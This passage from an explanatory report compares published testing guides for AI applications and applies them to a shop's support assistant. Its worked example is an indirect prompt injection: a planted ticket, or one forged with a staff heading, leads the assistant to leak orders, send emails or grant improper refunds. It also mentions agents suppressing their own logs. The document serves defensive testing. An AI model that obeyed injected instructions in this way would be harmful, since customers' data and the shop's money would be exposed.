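Both suppliers could be reporting honestly. Like the first, the second found no leaks or rogue emails through the chat window, the only entry point the first tried. The first could also easily have missed the improper refunds, because the requests that led to them contained no attack phrase. A third tester could use the grid to start with refunds through past tickets, but with only the ticks would have to plan the whole test again.

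## How far the published testing guides supply a method

The second supplier could fill in its grid because the shop's tester had already built a detailed plan. A company without such a tester would probably start from a published guide. The parts of the shop's plan suggest seven questions to ask of any guide: does it fix the scope, model the threats, derive test cases, set an order, require repeated runs, define a pass criterion, and require coverage and retesting?

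### The four guides

Of the published guides, the AI Testing Guide, which OWASP released in November 2025, is most like OWASP's older web testing guide. *OWASP AI Testing Guide v1*, a post about the release on the security blog Hacker Noob Tips, calls it the first comprehensive community standard for testing whether AI is trustworthy. That is a large claim for a first version, and OWASP still lists the guide as an "incubator" project, its label for early work. The guide does cover a wide range, including bias, toxic output and explainability as well as security.

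The best-supported count of test cases in version 1 of OWASP's AI testing guide is 32. The repository where OWASP keeps the guide's text has 32 case files, and Hacker Noob Tips lists the same 32 by name and number. skills.cat's *OWASP AI Testing*, an unofficial summary, gives 44. Version 1 was the only version in the repository at the end of 2025.

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) is the oldest of the four. Its intended readers range from professional attackers to business leaders. It divides the work into four areas: evaluating the model, testing the implementation, assessing the infrastructure and analysing behaviour at run time.

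The OWASP AI Exchange testing chapter, a web page that its editors keep revising, has separate procedures for agents, document retrieval, prompt injection and evasion. It also reviews testing tools, but the popularity figures in those reviews date from 2024.

Singapore's Starter Kit is the only one of the four guides from a government body. IMDA published it in January 2026, after a pilot in which more than 30 companies tested real applications and a consultation that drew comments from more than 60. It covers five risks: hallucination, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leakage and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. In August 2026 IMDA was still distributing version 1.0.

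### Seven questions

In the table, a dash means that OWASP's summary of the Red Teaming Guide leaves the question open.

| Question | AI Exchange chapter | Starter Kit | AI Testing Guide | Red Teaming Guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes scope? | Yes, by layer | Yes, mainly for text output | Partly: four layers to choose from | Partly: four areas |
| Models threats? | Yes | Partly: rates risks by how people use the product | Yes, before the test cases | – |
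| Derives cases? | Yes, by tailoring known attacks | Yes, as sets of test prompts | Partly: 32 general cases to adapt | – |
| Sets an order? | Partly | Yes: outputs, then components | Case numbers follow the layers, not priority | – |
| Requires repeated runs? | Yes, without a number | Yes, without a number | Not in the case format | – |
| Defines a pass criterion? | Yes: severity against likelihood | Yes: the owner sets a threshold first | Partly: which response reveals a flaw | – |
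| Demands coverage and retesting? | Yes, both | Yes, with coverage as breadth and depth | Partly: the layers can serve as headings | – |

OWASP AI Exchange divides a system into layers to set the scope of testing. An agent has four layers: the model's reasoning, tool execution, infrastructure, and messages between agents. Document retrieval adds five more, from document intake to the final answer. The support assistant is a single agent, so its tester could leave out messages between agents but would still have eight layers to consider.

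The Starter Kit covers less of the support assistant than its title suggests. IMDA wrote it for applications that generate text, and says that developments such as agents and systems that handle images will require later editions. It uses "red teaming" to mean probing the content an application produces, rather than attacking all of its software. The support assistant accepts photographs and can move money, so the shop would need other sources for some of its tests of both features.

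The guides differ most in how they identify threats. OWASP AI Exchange tells testers to list every tool, data source, trust boundary and external input before they start, much as the shop's tester did. IMDA has testers start with how people will use the application, decide which of the five risks apply to each use, and then rate the severity and likelihood of each risk. A connection to other systems raises the severity. Open-ended input raises the likelihood, and so does extra training of the model, because it can weaken the model's safeguards.

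This approach is quick, but it can miss an entry point. IMDA's worked example is an internal medical chatbot that summarises patients' histories and advises on how urgently to treat them. IMDA suggests that data leakage and adversarial prompts could matter less there because only staff use the chatbot. But a patient's history may include letters and forms that outsiders wrote, and any of those could contain an indirect prompt injection. A tester who had mapped the chatbot's inputs would have kept that risk on the list to test. IMDA does recommend a few simple tests even for risks that seem immaterial, which would give the tester some chance of noticing the problem.

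One of IMDA's own case studies does better. CREX, a startup whose software estimates hotels' carbon emissions from invoices and electricity bills, listed the risk that someone could manipulate the system into reporting zero emissions. Its list of uses began with the documents the software processes, so the entry point for such manipulation was hard to overlook.

IMDA recommends testing with prompts that resemble real use, at least 30 to 50 for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wide one. These sizes are reasonable for finding common faults but small for finding rare ones. If 50 different prompts produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still about 6%, and with 200 it is 1.5%. IMDA also warns that public test sets can't cover data leakage, because each application has different data to protect. The shop would have to write those prompts itself.

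### Where the guides disagree about order

IMDA has testers check the finished application's answers first, then examine components such as filters and document search to find out why an answer was wrong. The shop's tester worked in the opposite order, calling the tools and querying the search before sending any attacks through the model.

IMDA's order suits a company that mainly wants to know whether its chatbot gives acceptable answers, since component tests take effort and may prove unnecessary if the answers are fine. It's a poor order for security, because tests run through the model can fail to reveal a missing access check. IMDA partly accepts this, saying that component tests remain useful when the outputs look satisfactory because an application can answer correctly after retrieving the wrong documents.

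According to IMDA, a tester can test a component either by running it alone or by switching it off and seeing how the whole application changes. In Maiorano's experiment, switching off the rate limit would have exposed the hidden leak.

The OWASP AI Exchange gives reasons for running some tests before others, but it doesn't give a complete order. The case numbers in OWASP's AI Testing Guide are even less help with this. A tester who followed them would test explainability, case 14 of the application layer, long before supply-chain tampering, the first case of the infrastructure layer. The numbers work well as references, and OWASP probably intended them only for that.

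### Repeated runs and pass criteria

NVISO's *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit* (2026) argues that test suites built for deterministic software, which gives the same output for the same input, do not work on AI. This is right about the model but too broad for the rest of the application, where a single direct check can still show whether a vulnerability exists.

Neither OWASP AI Exchange nor IMDA specifies a number of runs, and no single number would suit every product. IMDA suggests calculating the average, lowest and highest scores across runs to show typical, worst and best behaviour. The lowest and highest scores mean little unless the tester also reports the number of runs, because a rare failure is more likely to appear in 100 runs than in five.

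IMDA underestimates, in a footnote, how many prompts are needed to detect rare failures. It says that detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence would take roughly 10,000 prompts. But the chance of seeing at least one such failure in 10,000 independent prompts is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000 prompts. The corrected figure strengthens IMDA's conclusion that brute force is impractical for rare failures, but anyone who used the footnote's figure as a sample size would be badly overconfident.

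For pass criteria, the most useful feature of IMDA's Starter Kit is that thresholds are chosen before any test is run, in the first of its three steps. OWASP AI Exchange has the owner weigh severity against likelihood after an attack has succeeded. That allows for details nobody foresaw, but it also lets an owner under pressure to launch dismiss a leak as minor. The shop could combine the two approaches by setting limits in advance, as its managers did for leaks, emails and refunds, and using the later judgement only for harms it hadn't listed.

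OWASP AI Exchange also advises giving a system little credit for resisting reworded attacks when the harm would be severe. Having to try many variations mostly stops casual users who want to embarrass the company, but attack tools produce variations automatically.

### Threats and layers in the AI Testing Guide

In the AI Testing Guide's repository, OWASP puts threat modelling before all the test cases, although this guide is the one most easily mistaken for a ready-made plan. The tester maps known threats onto the parts of the system, then adds threats to responsible use of AI, which include matters such as fairness. *OWASP AI Testing Guide Explained*, an introduction by the training company Practical DevSecOps, says a team would do this while planning the product, using Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) to decide what the threat model should include.

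The test cases then fall into four layers. Hacker Noob Tips describes what each is for, and the last column shows how the support assistant might fit:

| Layer | Cases | What the tests examine | Parts of the support assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | 14 | Prompts, interfaces and the logic that connects them | Chat window, system prompt, ticket search |
| Model | 7 | Robustness, alignment and resistance to attack | The supplier's model |
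| Infrastructure | 6 | Pipelines, orchestration and the running environment | The software that runs tool calls, installed packages |
| Data | 5 | Integrity, privacy and origin of data | Tickets, help articles, order records |

The layers should help a team divide the work. For example, the shop's developers can answer questions about ticket search, but only the supplier can answer most questions about how the model was trained.

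### One test case, step by step

Hacker Noob Tips reports that every case follows the same four steps: define an objective, execute the test, interpret the response and recommend a remedy. Each case also comes with payloads, meaning the attack inputs to send, and the responses that would reveal a flaw. The second application case, AITG-APP-02, is for indirect prompt injection. Here is how the shop's tester could apply it to the planted ticket:

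| Step | Applied to the planted ticket | What the tester still has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Define objective | Find out whether instructions in a retrieved ticket can change what the assistant does | Which harm matters, and which other entry points to test |
| Execute test | Plant a payload in a ticket and ask a question that retrieves it | Two customer accounts, a check that the search finds the ticket, the number of runs |
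| Interpret response | Look for an action that the customer didn't request | A detection rule based on the tool log, a definition of an invalid run, the shop's limit |
| Recommend remedy | Restrict ticket search and the email tool | A retest of the repaired parts |

The first column of entries already goes well beyond anything in a Top 10. A tester who had only the term "prompt injection" might never think to put text in a document, but with this case would know to do so, have something to send, and know roughly what to look for.

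The third step is the weakest for an assistant with tools, because "response" suggests the text of the reply, which may give no sign of the leak. Testers should also count tool calls and changes in stored data as part of the response.

The four steps also include no obvious point at which to repeat a test. A tester could plant one ticket, ask one question, see a harmless reply and mark the case as done.

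### Is a guide arranged by risk only a longer list?

A sceptic could say that OWASP has replaced the ten headings of its LLM Top 10 with 32. Many of the 32 closely resemble entries in the earlier list, including prompt injection, sensitive data leak, unsafe outputs and supply-chain tampering. A manager could put the 32 into a spreadsheet as easily as the ten and reward a supplier for ticking them all.

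The planted ticket shows how far this objection holds. Going by their titles, at least six of the cases that OWASP lists could apply to it:

- indirect prompt injection, sensitive data leak and agentic behaviour limits, in the application layer;
- plugin boundary violations and capability misuse, in the infrastructure layer;
- runtime exfiltration, in the data layer.

One attack therefore spans three layers and six test cases, just as it had several labels in every taxonomy. If the shop gave each layer to a different person, one might confirm that the model sometimes follows instructions in a ticket, another that the email tool accepts any address, and a third that the database protects order records well. All three results could be accurate without anyone having tried the whole chain. The tester would have to get the chain from the threat model, and a hurried team might skip that step because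 the test cases look complete without it.

The number of cases completed can also mislead. Six of the 32 concern the model's development or training: poisoned training sets, membership inference (determining whether a particular record was in the training data), inversion (reconstructing that data), fine-tuning poisoning, theft of the model during development, and exposure of training data. The shop put the model's training out of scope. A supplier who reported "26 of 32 cases completed" might have done everything the shop asked for, or might have left out the planted ticket.

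But the objection doesn't apply to the individual test cases. A risk-list entry describes a danger and some ways to reduce it, whereas a test case specifies an input and an observation that would count as a failure. Two testers using the same case would at least do similar things, and a third could check their work. That is most of what Christey's buyer lacked when two suppliers both wrote "prompt injection: passed".

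A guide's length can also be useful. The OWASP AI Exchange procedures for document retrieval include tests that the shop's plan lacks, even though the shop's tester was careful. One is to forge a document's author, date or source and see whether the assistant gives it more weight. The shop's attacker could head a ticket "Returns team: policy update". Another is to upload malformed documents to attack the software that reads them, which doesn't depend on how the model responds. A third is to copy the vector store, the database that the search uses, and try to reconstruct the original text from the numbers in it.

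A longer list is therefore useful for checking a finished plan. After completing the threat model, the tester goes through the 32 cases and asks why the plan omits each one. Six can reasonably be left out because the supplier trains the model. The shop had no reason for omitting forged authors, so the plan needs a test for them.

### Whether scripts crowd out discovery

Some critics worry instead that there is already too much procedure. People usually find new failures by trying odd ideas, and a tester with 2,100 scheduled runs may have no time for that. Rehberger's attack on Claude Code, which succeeded where the scripted runs had failed, is the best example so far.

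Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that red teaming began as an exercise in critical thinking and has narrowed to finding flaws in individual models. They want teams to examine how models, users and their surroundings interact, which is hard to set out as a fixed procedure.

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) surveyed industry exercises and research in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* and found that people used "red-teaming" for activities with very different aims, methods and ways of reporting. They warned that presenting it as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater". None of the four guides existed then, and a lack of agreed procedure was a large part of the problem. A company could hire skilled people to test for a week and publicize the exercise without telling outsiders what the testers had tried.

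The guides let testers combine predefined tests with open-ended exploration. IMDA recommends fixed test sets for foreseeable failures and red teaming for unforeseeable ones. It divides red teaming into targeted work, which starts from a defined list of harms, and open-ended work, which doesn't. OWASP AI Exchange likewise separates coverage-driven testing from adversarial exercises in which a team picks a goal, such as stealing data, and pursues it across several sessions by any route. It even calls tailoring ordinary attacks a creative process.

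In one of IMDA's case studies, from late 2024, experts from nine Asian countries wrote a taxonomy of how stereotypes appear in each country, then tried to draw them out of language models in their own languages. They found that cultural bias was not uncommon in everyday use, without adversarial tricks. The taxonomy evidently didn't stop them from finding bias, but the exercise can't show whether it helped, because no second group worked without one.

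The other case, a test of the customer-service chatbot at Singapore's Changi Airport, is less encouraging. A company called Prism Eval used a tool that writes attacks, scores the replies and refines its next attempt. The airport and Prism Eval had first chosen six categories of behaviour to look for, including misinformation, hate and illegal activities. These may have been the right ones for an airport worried about public trust. If the shop copied them, however, the tool could write thousands of attacks without testing for an improper refund, because it adapts the wording of its attacks but people still have to work out what could go wrong.

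The practical answer is to give exploration its own time and ask the explorer to keep a record. The shop's schedule already does the first. For the second, a tester taking up the refund cases that the second supplier never reached might write this after a session:

| Field | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the assistant trust a document more if it seems to come from staff? |
| Time | Three hours |
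| Entry points | Past tickets and uploaded files |
| Ideas tried | Forged staff heading, forged date, a file that claims to be the shop's refund policy |
| Observation | A ticket headed "Returns team: policy update" led the assistant to offer an improper refund in 2 of 3 tries |
| Added to the plan | The same heading as a new wording, with 20 runs |
| Not tried | Photographs; any language except English |

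The record takes a few minutes to make and doesn't show the tester what to try next. But it shows the shop that nobody has explored photographs, and it lets someone repeat a lucky find as a test after the repair.

Such a record can't give coverage as a percentage, because nobody knows how many ideas there are to try. It should also name the explorers or at least describe their skills, because three hours from someone who has broken similar assistants are worth more than three hours from a beginner, and the table would otherwise look the same for both. IMDA advises using more technical people for adversarial work and a mixture of people for open-ended work.

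### Testing a product that keeps changing

Even a test with plenty of exploration describes the application only as it was at the time. SoftwareSeni's *OWASP AI Testing Guide*, a software company's account of the current guidance, reports that an April 2026 OWASP publication on red teaming tools objects to treating a test as a gate before release. By the time testers finish with an agent, one of its tools may behave differently or a new one may have been connected. On this view, a company that runs a fixed set of tests every quarter is using tests designed for an earlier version of the agent.

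That description fits some products much better than others. An agent that uses a dozen outside services can change without its owner doing anything. The support assistant has only three tools, and the shop controls all of them, so they change only when the shop changes them. But the supplier can release a new version of the assistant's model, and customers write new tickets every day.

The guides do cover monitoring and retesting after release, though mostly in less detail than testing before it. IMDA concentrates on the period before launch, but it calls monitoring afterwards essential and tells companies to repeat the relevant tests after each repair. Practical DevSecOps also recommends watching a live system for attacks and for gradual changes in the model's behaviour.

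A calendar is a poor way to decide when to retest. The shop could tie its tests to events instead:

| Event | What to run |
|---|---|
| Any new version of the software | Automated direct checks of the tools and ticket search |
| A new model or system prompt | All the attack cases and the normal-use checks |
| A new tool or source of documents | A fresh map of the system, then new test cases |
| A real attack or a suspicious alert | A test case based on what happened |

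The shop could run the full set of attacks overnight after changing models. A person would still have to read the flagged transcripts, which is likely to limit how often the shop can run the tests.

Monitoring can reuse much of the test plan. The rule that flags a leak in testing when an email to an outside address contains an order number can also raise an alarm in the live system. OWASP AI Exchange recommends testing that an agent under attack can't suppress or alter its own logs, which makes such alarms more trustworthy. It also recommends confirming that deleting a document removes it from the search index and deletes any temporary copies, because a leftover copy of a malicious ticket could keep causing order leaks after the shop deletes the original.

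However, a leak or a rogue email can't be undone by the time an alarm goes off. To prevent them, the shop has to rely mainly on the restrictions in its code and on tests of those restrictions, and use monitoring to find what both have missed.
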